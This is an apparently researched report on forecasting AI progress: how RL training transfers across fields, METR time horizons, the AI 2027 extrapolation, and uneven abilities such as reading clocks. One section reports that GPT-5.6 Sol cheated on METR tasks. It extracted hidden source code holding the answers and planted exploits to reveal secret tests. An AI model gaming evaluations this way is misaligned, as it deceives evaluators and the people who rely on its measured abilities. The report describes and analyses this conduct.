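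There is little sign that more training on checkable questions closes the rest of the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval and 65.0 per cent on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the spillover was substantial but came early and then stopped, which is evidence against the expectation of some forecasters that RLVR will improve open-ended work as developers scale it up.

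More strangely, practice on chat improved mathematics about as much as practice on mathematics did. Chat requests can't have taught the model much about competition problems. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning of either kind brought out skills the model already had from reading mathematics on the internet, which Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling. Most of the gains in mathematics and code were in place after 1,000 prompts, which fits this explanation. Yin and colleagues show that the model made fewer reasoning errors and did not merely format its answers better, but a model could make fewer errors by more consistently using an approach it already knew. If that is what happened, the experiment provides little evidence about whether months of further training in one field would keep helping in others.

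The conversation benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of judgement. The reward model and the AI judges both give higher scores to the kind of reply that people like, so the chat training closely resembled the test. Writing a reply that people like is also quite a different skill from choosing a good research project.

Training can transfer better in one direction than the other, even between two fields where answers can be checked. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but training on programming barely improved their choices in mathematics. The paper suggests that program tests give a noisier signal, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. If the same holds for leading models, programming, the field on which AI companies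 spend the most, may be one of the less useful fields for improving ability in others.

Developers may not need far transfer if they can make judgement tasks checkable. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended writing into a game modelled on *Who Is the Spy?*, in which players have different information and try to identify the odd one out. The program that sets up the game has the answer, so it can reward players automatically. Training on the game improved summaries and creative writing, and also mathematics. This lets developers use RLVR on more tasks, but someone still has to invent a suitable game for each kind of work.

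### Unfamiliar games and rare programming languages

All of these experiments used small models. Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, so they look for tasks that the developers probably never trained on and check whether newer models do better on them.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 positions from a puzzle version of a well-known game, each with a single best move. To keep developers from preparing for the test, Epoch has not named the game or published any prompts, example positions or model transcripts. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models have improved at these puzzles even though it seems unlikely that developers trained them on the game by reinforcement learning. The models have presumably read about the game and may have practised on others like it, so the result is good evidence of near transfer.

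Newly invented games give a similar result. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) tested language models on games that a language model had designed and coded, against opponents trained by self-play. None of the tested models could have trained on these games beforehand. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9 per cent of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31 to 36 per cent on average. The reasoning models had received much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but they also generate more reasoning before each move, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

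MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests transfer between programming languages. A model gets the documentation for an existing program and a copy that it can run but whose code it cannot read. It must then write a new program that behaves the same way. In the leaderboard version, models rewrite each of 15 programs twice without internet access, generally once in Go, a common language, and once in Ada, a rare one. Epoch reports that models do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones.

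A model that had only memorised typical Go or Python code could not do this. But Ada is a conventional language, so a model that has worked out what a program should do mainly has to express familiar ideas in a different syntax. The original programs are also open source, and a model that remembered their code would have an advantage in every language, which would make the gap between common and rare languages look smaller. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* quotes the researchers' view that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

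Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, argue that high scores on ordinary coding benchmarks increasingly reflect memorisation. They propose testing models in five languages that are much stranger than Ada and that almost nobody uses. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. Such languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, and developers have no commercial reason to train models on them.

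*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reports that strong coding agents work around an unfamiliar programming language by writing a program in a familiar one to generate the code, and that their performance drops sharply when this is forbidden. Python helper code derived from Claude Opus greatly improved two weaker models, while written advice about the strategy did not. Metaprogramming is a real skill, and a human programmer might well use it too. But it works by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and many tasks that require judgement can't be converted this way.

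### Chess and a long board game

Chess is a common counterexample to the idea that training in mathematics and code improves everything. A computer can check chess moves with little compute and generate endless practice, so developers could train a language model to play well. Weak play would therefore show that years of progress on other checkable problems had not carried over to chess, rather than showing a limit of RLVR.

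Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the best move in 100 new positions, each given as a line of text. When Epoch released it in December, the best model scored less than 40 per cent, months after experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, scored between 40 and 75 per cent on samples of 20 puzzles. These samples were slightly harder than the full set, so the model did worse than all five players.

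These were experienced players, and a beginner would do far worse, so the model's chess was weak mainly in comparison with its mathematics. The result also predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Models have since improved quickly at another strategy game, the card game Slay the Spire. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported in October 2026 that leading models could barely beat it a few months earlier but now win over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. The game is popular, though, so developers may have trained on it.

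EBR-bench tests whether a model can learn from repeatedly playing a more obscure game, Earthborne Rangers. In this card game, a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives, 21 of which count towards the score. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the tested part once. If models could learn an unfamiliar task through repeated attempts, they would depend less on transfer from their training.

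At first, AI models could not improve at the game through practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, even though the models could take notes and knew that only the last games counted. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly made the tactical mistake of chasing objectives before dealing with threats. They took 2.1 points of fatigue, the game's version of damage, per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks of cards, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch concluded that AI systems were still "fairly limited by their training distributions".

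That conclusion already needs revising. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, which compares a model's scores with and without eight practice games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering what it could do, though the best human player had discovered it. Epoch then banned the card to measure a wider range of skills.

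The benchmark may understate how well models can learn. An outside audit found that the way it handles notes and memory held models back, and Epoch accepts that it probably does not measure their upper limit. On the other hand, developers have known about the game since July, and Epoch thought that focused training could raise scores. Such training would explain a high first score more easily than it explains the gain from practice, because a model that had already mastered the game in training would have little left to learn.

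### Is there a threshold?

Some people think reinforcement learning has reached, or will soon reach, a point where training improves everything at once. They call this a "GPT-3 moment for RL". Before GPT-3, developers usually tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had learned from such a wide range of text that it could attempt many tasks given only an instruction or a few examples. Reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks might have the same effect. If so, the small experiments understate how far the gains from training can spread, because they cover only one or a few fields.

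Others expect each field to need its own training data, as in the contingent explanation of why benchmark scores rise together. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks models have generalised to some extent but is unsure how much of that came from training on more tasks.

The two sides make different predictions about how much practice a model needs to become competent in a new field. If there is a threshold, a model trained in fifty fields should need much less than one trained in five. If every field needs its own data, both models should need about the same amount. A developer could test this by leaving one field out of training and varying the number of others.

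The AI companies may already have results like these. If so, Wiblin says, they aren't publishing them, and outsiders remain "incredibly in the dark" about the size of the spillover from RLVR. He considers this uncertainty one of the four main reasons some people in the industry expect superintelligence in 2028 and others expect it in 15 to 25 years. If spillover is weak, models could become superhuman programmers and still be mediocre at running a small business or a research programme. If it is strong, more RLVR might be enough to bring them to human level at such work. Epoch AI also regards the question as open. It thinks models' reasoning is already quite flexible, but that generalisation becomes less certain further from the training tasks, especially where success is hard to check.

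Far transfer matters less for forecasts about AI research, because much of that work consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. For the rest of the work, developers can try to train judgement directly, as Yin and colleagues did for conversation. A reward model can learn what makes a good chat reply because people can recognise one quickly. Building a reward model for research directions is much harder, because even experts may need months to find out whether a choice was good.

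## What does the length of tasks add to test scores?

A score of 80 per cent on a coding benchmark gives little idea of how large a job a model can do. METR tries to measure this with time horizons. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and many short-timeline forecasts extrapolate that growth.

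### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Tasks in the original collection took people between about a second and 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people whose times are measured as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who work as fast as they can. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

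METR then gives each model six attempts at every task. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t)),

where t is the time people need, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope β is how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. The Epoch index infers a task's difficulty from the scores of the models themselves, whereas METR gets it from people.

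For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon on the original tasks at 289 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon at only 27 minutes. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the longer length and 4 to 1 at the shorter, and the two lengths are 3.42 doublings apart. The slope of the curve is therefore ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.405, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the model's chance of completing it, based on the curve, is about 33 per cent.

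By this estimate, the model, with a horizon of nearly five hours, still fails a fifth of tasks that take a person 27 minutes and completes a third of those that take two working days. Much of the variation is between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

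A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can keep working. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing small problems together, because METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

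### From hours to a working month

Forecasters like this measure because they can compare it with real projects. Nobody knows what score on MATH a model would need to do a month of research, but a horizon of a month at least seems like a plausible answer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calls it the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive. It also saturates more slowly than a percentage score, because a horizon can keep growing as long as someone adds longer tasks. One chart can therefore cover models from GPT-2, with a horizon of seconds, to those of 2026.

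The growth is also regular enough to extrapolate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The growth rate depends on the period and, to some extent, the tasks. In January 2026 METR revised its suite, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks, and got the following doubling times.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
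|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the revised figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for them. That is partly why the first row hardly changes.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Getting from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that takes about 340 days, until January 2027. At one every 122 days, or four months, it takes about 460 days, until May 2027. At the long-run rate of one every 196.5 days, it takes about 750 days, until February 2028.

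The starting point is at least as uncertain as the speed. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 122 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 450 days | 620 days | 990 days |
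| 12 hours | 340 days | 460 days | 750 days |
| 66 hours | 120 days | 160 days | 260 days |

The range is wide, but almost all of it falls before the end of 2028. The original trend pointed to 2030, so the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about two years, even if growth has since returned to its old rate. The best argument for taking time horizons seriously is that they have grown by a factor of thousands, so an error of a factor of three changes the forecast by months rather than decades.

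It is much less clear what the model could do on that date. It would still fail half of the month-long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons. Reaching 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks would therefore take 2.3 more doublings, or about nine months at the four-month rate.

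Most month-long jobs also involve other people, while every task in METR's original suite is self-contained. In a post on the measure's limitations, one of the METR paper's main authors considers an AI with a three-year horizon. It might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gives it normal feedback, or it might be able to do the project with no feedback. The tasks can't show which is true, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person.

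### What could be wrong with the numbers?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a capable newcomer. The people it times get the same instructions as the model and have little background knowledge, much like a contractor on the first day. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours. Someone who had worked on the code for years would often finish them sooner, possibly much sooner.

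Only 31 tasks in the revised suite take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. It relies on estimates for the others. When METR changed the suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed.

These values are so sensitive because the slope is shallow. Near the midpoint of Claude Opus 4.5's curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about 10 percentage points. An error of 10 points in the measured success rate, equivalent to about three of 31 long tasks, would therefore change the horizon by roughly a factor of two.

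High-reliability horizons are even harder to measure. METR fits a single curve with two parameters, so the 50 and 80 per cent horizons are not independent. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80 per cent horizon can fall even though it is no worse at easy tasks. This may be one reason why Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was almost eleven times its 80 per cent horizon, when the usual ratio is five. The METR author thinks measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

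The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

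An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. If METR's estimates for the long tasks it never timed are too high, the real growth would be slower. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the best people got the hardest tasks without more data from METR.

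Even if the time humans need for each task were measured perfectly, one doubling of task length may be harder for AI than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty for AI is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

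Some of the rapid growth since 2023 could be an artefact of this flat stretch, because GPT-4 started at about four minutes. But growth stayed fast beyond it. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Two noisy measurements can't establish a rate, but they make it unlikely that the flat stretch explains all of the acceleration.

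The choice of tasks could also exaggerate progress. METR, like most benchmark builders, mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two. If these tasks tend to involve work that is easy to automate, the trend will be faster than on a random sample of work.

### When a model outgrows the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By 2026 METR had too few tasks that models usually failed. It now warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and its researcher David Rein said of Claude Opus 4.6's result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

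METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. Its measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
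|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is almost 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible because a customer who asked for a working program would not want a stolen answer. But this probably makes the estimate too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

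METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. If METR has to use the trend to interpret the latest horizons, forecasters cannot easily use those horizons to test whether the trend is continuing.

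METR has since made the test harder. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

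Longer tasks raise the longest time horizon METR can measure, but METR has to estimate how long those tasks would take people, which weakens the measure. Timing several experts on the same months-long task would be extremely expensive. The horizon's main advantage over other scores is that it comes from watching people work, and METR can least afford to do that for the longest tasks.

### Horizons in other fields

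A horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other tasks. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) gives chess as a cautionary example. If researchers had used chess as their test in the early 1990s, a similar analysis would have given AI systems horizons of hours or days, even though those systems could do almost nothing besides play chess.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looks for the same trend in nine existing benchmarks. Many of these publish only a model's overall score, which is not enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the score. The individual results are rough, and many of the benchmarks lack proper human timings.

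Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025 and were doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system, which METR assessed by a different method, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

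A horizon 50 times shorter is only 5.6 doublings behind, which is less than two years at a doubling every four months. If every field improved at that rate, even large differences in level would mean short delays. But at the pace of self-driving, 5.6 doublings would take more than nine years. Forecasts for most cognitive work therefore depend on the growth rates in the slowest important fields, and METR had data on only a few of those. METR says the benchmarks it used mostly leave out the skills of management and nursing.

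In some fields, the length of a task is a poor measure of its difficulty. Models answer questions about long videos only somewhat less accurately than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7 per cent on videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent on those of 30 to 60 minutes. A naive extrapolation from these scores would put its time horizon at over 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model can do 16 hours of work, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments of it. More puzzlingly, OpenAI found that a model's success on the freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark had no clear relation to the price of the job, although expensive jobs would presumably take longer.

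### Longer horizons on easily checked software

Models' time horizons vary widely even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that METR's figures greatly understate what models can do when results are easy and inexpensive to check and the work requires no new ideas. He estimated that the 50 per cent horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, whereas he had expected it to be about four times longer.

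Greenblatt thinks this is because a model can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them. A bad decision early on does little damage, because a test will fail and the model can try again. Easy checking also lets the developer train the model on many tasks of this kind. Greenblatt thinks the model's ability to check its own work matters more, because models do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the developer can check during training.

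He tried the models on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, then let the models run almost unaided. They completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, they made a few days' to slightly more than a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at choosing which ones to pursue.

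These are one researcher's estimates for projects that he didn't name, and nobody timed a human team on them. They may also break METR's rule against counting many short tasks as one long one. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the models succeeded partly because such projects are easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole. If so, a year of this work may need much less sustained planning than a year one person spends on a difficult problem. Greenblatt also expects horizons at 90 per cent reliability to be far shorter, more like hours or days.

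The results still led him to almost double his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 to just under 30 per cent. He did not raise it further because most AI research is not like his software projects. Its experiments are often expensive, and choosing and interpreting them takes judgement, which he sees improving much more slowly in models. On tasks picked at random from inside an AI company, he estimates that models' horizons are a half or a third of METR's figures.

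A model's time horizon can therefore vary by a factor of 40 or more between kinds of programming. A forecaster has to decide which kind matters for the event in question before drawing a trend line.

### How AI 2027 extends the line

The AI Futures Project used task length to forecast AI progress in AI 2027, with a method it called time-horizon extension. The forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 working months. Eli Lifland's was 10 working years, because real work is harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

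Both gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Lifland gave it a probability of 45 per cent, the same as for ordinary exponential growth, and 10 per cent to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes T months, the time for n doublings is then

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

From March 2025, the central values give the following dates.

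| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full simulation also added time to make the system fast and cheap, subtracted a little time because companies have better models than they release, and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. Across many runs with different values, the median for both forecasters was 2027.

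A critic who writes as titotal objected that the forecast comes mostly from the choice of an accelerating curve. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to zero, so the total time can never exceed 10T, or 45 months, and the curve reaches an infinite horizon within that time wherever it starts. If the starting horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the curve would reach 10 working years only about eight months later. It is hard to believe that a system so much weaker would be less than a year behind. titotal also argued that several different curves fit the past data well and then diverge completely.

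AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data and concedes some errors. One of these, a bug in calculating how much AI speeds up research, moved the median by nine months on its own. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, and a few of the forecasters' own, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

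The forecasters defended the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that doubling time should depend on how capable the system is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it also means the model works only if the forecasters have matched the right doubling time to the right horizon.

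Some forecasters expect growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to accelerate, for two reasons. First, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Second, longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. A system that can do a one-year project may need little more to do a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

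The first argument shows at most that growth accelerates before such an AI arrives. It doesn't show that acceleration begins at 15 minutes, because the horizon could grow at a steady rate until shortly before the AI arrives. The second argument is plausible, and Greenblatt believes it already describes easily checked software, where models can recover from their mistakes. But it doesn't establish how quickly the doubling times shorten. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of programming. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 per cent. Replacing 10 per cent with 7 in the formula above changes the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 64.

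The METR author notes that in a later AI Futures model this one parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Years of data support a straight extrapolation over three or four doublings, but a forecast that relies on doubling times shrinking over sixteen doublings mostly reflects the forecaster's judgement about the shape of the curve.

### Is the trend speeding up or slowing down?

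Even the straight extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that favours a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been increasing reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and can't keep up that pace once it makes up a large part of their computing budget.

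There is also evidence of acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with the research. If the acceleration continues, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time are too cautious. But the measure is an index of benchmark scores for one company's models, so it can't show that the length of real tasks grew at the same pace.

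In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of these extrapolations, uses data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. He found that the length of real research tasks the models can complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. The comparison covers only four months, about one doubling at the recent rate, and the mix of tasks that staff give the models may have changed. If the difference persists for another year, however, it will be hard to attribute to noise, and forecasters would have to treat each hour on METR's measure as representing less and less real work over time.

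## If the ability is general, why is it so uneven?

Time horizons differ by a factor of 40 or more between fields, and benchmark scores can be just as uneven. In July 2025, experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, the best model in a test of clock reading got the time right on 13 per cent of clock faces. This unevenness is a problem for anyone who reads benchmark gains as growth in general ability, because a general ability should improve clock reading as well as mathematics.

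### The experiment behind the phrase

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" in their 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In their study with Boston Consulting Group, 758 consultants did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, then the best model available. A journal published the final version in March 2026, according to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute (2026).

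About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. The other half used company figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting.

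| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average quality rating, product tasks | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answer to business problem | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average coherence rating, business problem | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, consultants with AI did better work and finished about 25 per cent faster. On the business problem, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer, yet their answers got higher ratings for coherence. Those who had the guide did worst, though the difference between them and the AI users without it could be chance.

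These results describe people using a 2023 model, and a current model might well solve the business problem. The experiment also can't show how common such tasks were, since the researchers picked that problem to be too hard for GPT-4. The more lasting finding is that the consultants, who knew this kind of work well, could not easily tell which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. Those tasks seemed about as hard to them as the ones it would get right.

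### Can models read clocks yet?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, contrasts AI's gold medal in mathematics with its difficulty reading analogue clocks. The best model read 50.1 per cent of clocks correctly, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. (The report's main text gives the model's score as 50.6 per cent.) When models were wrong, their median error was one to three hours, while the median error for people was three minutes.

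The figures come from ClockBench, a set of 180 clock designs by Alek Safar. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports the first results, and Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* gives a later record. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, gives the record a year after the launch.

| Date | Best score on ClockBench |
|---|---|
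| September 2025 | 13.3% |
| January 2026 | 39.4% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% |

People score about 90 per cent, so their lead over the best model fell from 76 points to 24 in a year. Models still can't reliably tell the time, but the 50 per cent figure was out of date within six months.

The improvement does not look like a by-product of general progress. In an earlier leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 High scored 11.1 per cent and GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 per cent, even though GPT-5 High reasons for longer and is stronger on most benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL showed the same pattern, with 14.4 per cent for the version that reasons at length and 39.4 per cent for the ordinary one.

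Newer models still differ widely in how well they read clocks. *Time Wizard*, which describes a specialised clock-reading model, reports a test on 200 photographs. The specialised model and GPT-5.6 Sol read the time to within a minute about equally often, while Claude Fable 5.1 trailed the specialised model by 38 points and Claude Opus 5 by 44. The developer was testing its own product, but gaps this large among leading models are unlikely to be noise.

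Targeted training seems to matter most. When researchers trained an open model with 11 billion parameters on photographs of real clocks, its accuracy rose from about 1 per cent to 46 per cent. Training on artificial images worked less well. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, models trained on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved on familiar styles. They did not improve on real photographs or on dials with unusual features, whereas a child who has learned to read one clock can usually read most others.

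Drawing clocks is also still hard for AI. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators to draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in only 34 per cent of images. If errors on the three clocks were independent, about 70 per cent of individual clocks would have been right. When the request did not mention a time, 67 per cent of images from the full set of models had every clock at 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. Giving the current models a drawing of the correct dial raised their success rate to 75 per cent.

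### Other weak spots

Some other well-known gaps have nearly closed. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 to 66.3 per cent, within 6 percentage points of human performance. Robots are still far behind. They succeeded at 12 per cent of real household tasks, compared with 89.4 per cent of tasks in one simulated test, although part of this gap is due to their hardware.

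Other gaps may exist only because nobody has tested the latest models. The same report puts the best score on Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, at 66 per cent, below the human baseline of 74.4 per cent. But the ranking is poor evidence of what the best systems can do, because it has no models from 2026 and its leader is a small model with 8 billion parameters.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tests newer models on reading professional charts such as contour maps and survival curves. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 71 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3 per cent. Astra does far better on the hardest tier of FrontierMath than on these charts, but this is weaker evidence of uneven ability than it looks, because most people can't read the charts at all and Astra may well be above the human average on both tests.

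### Measuring jaggedness

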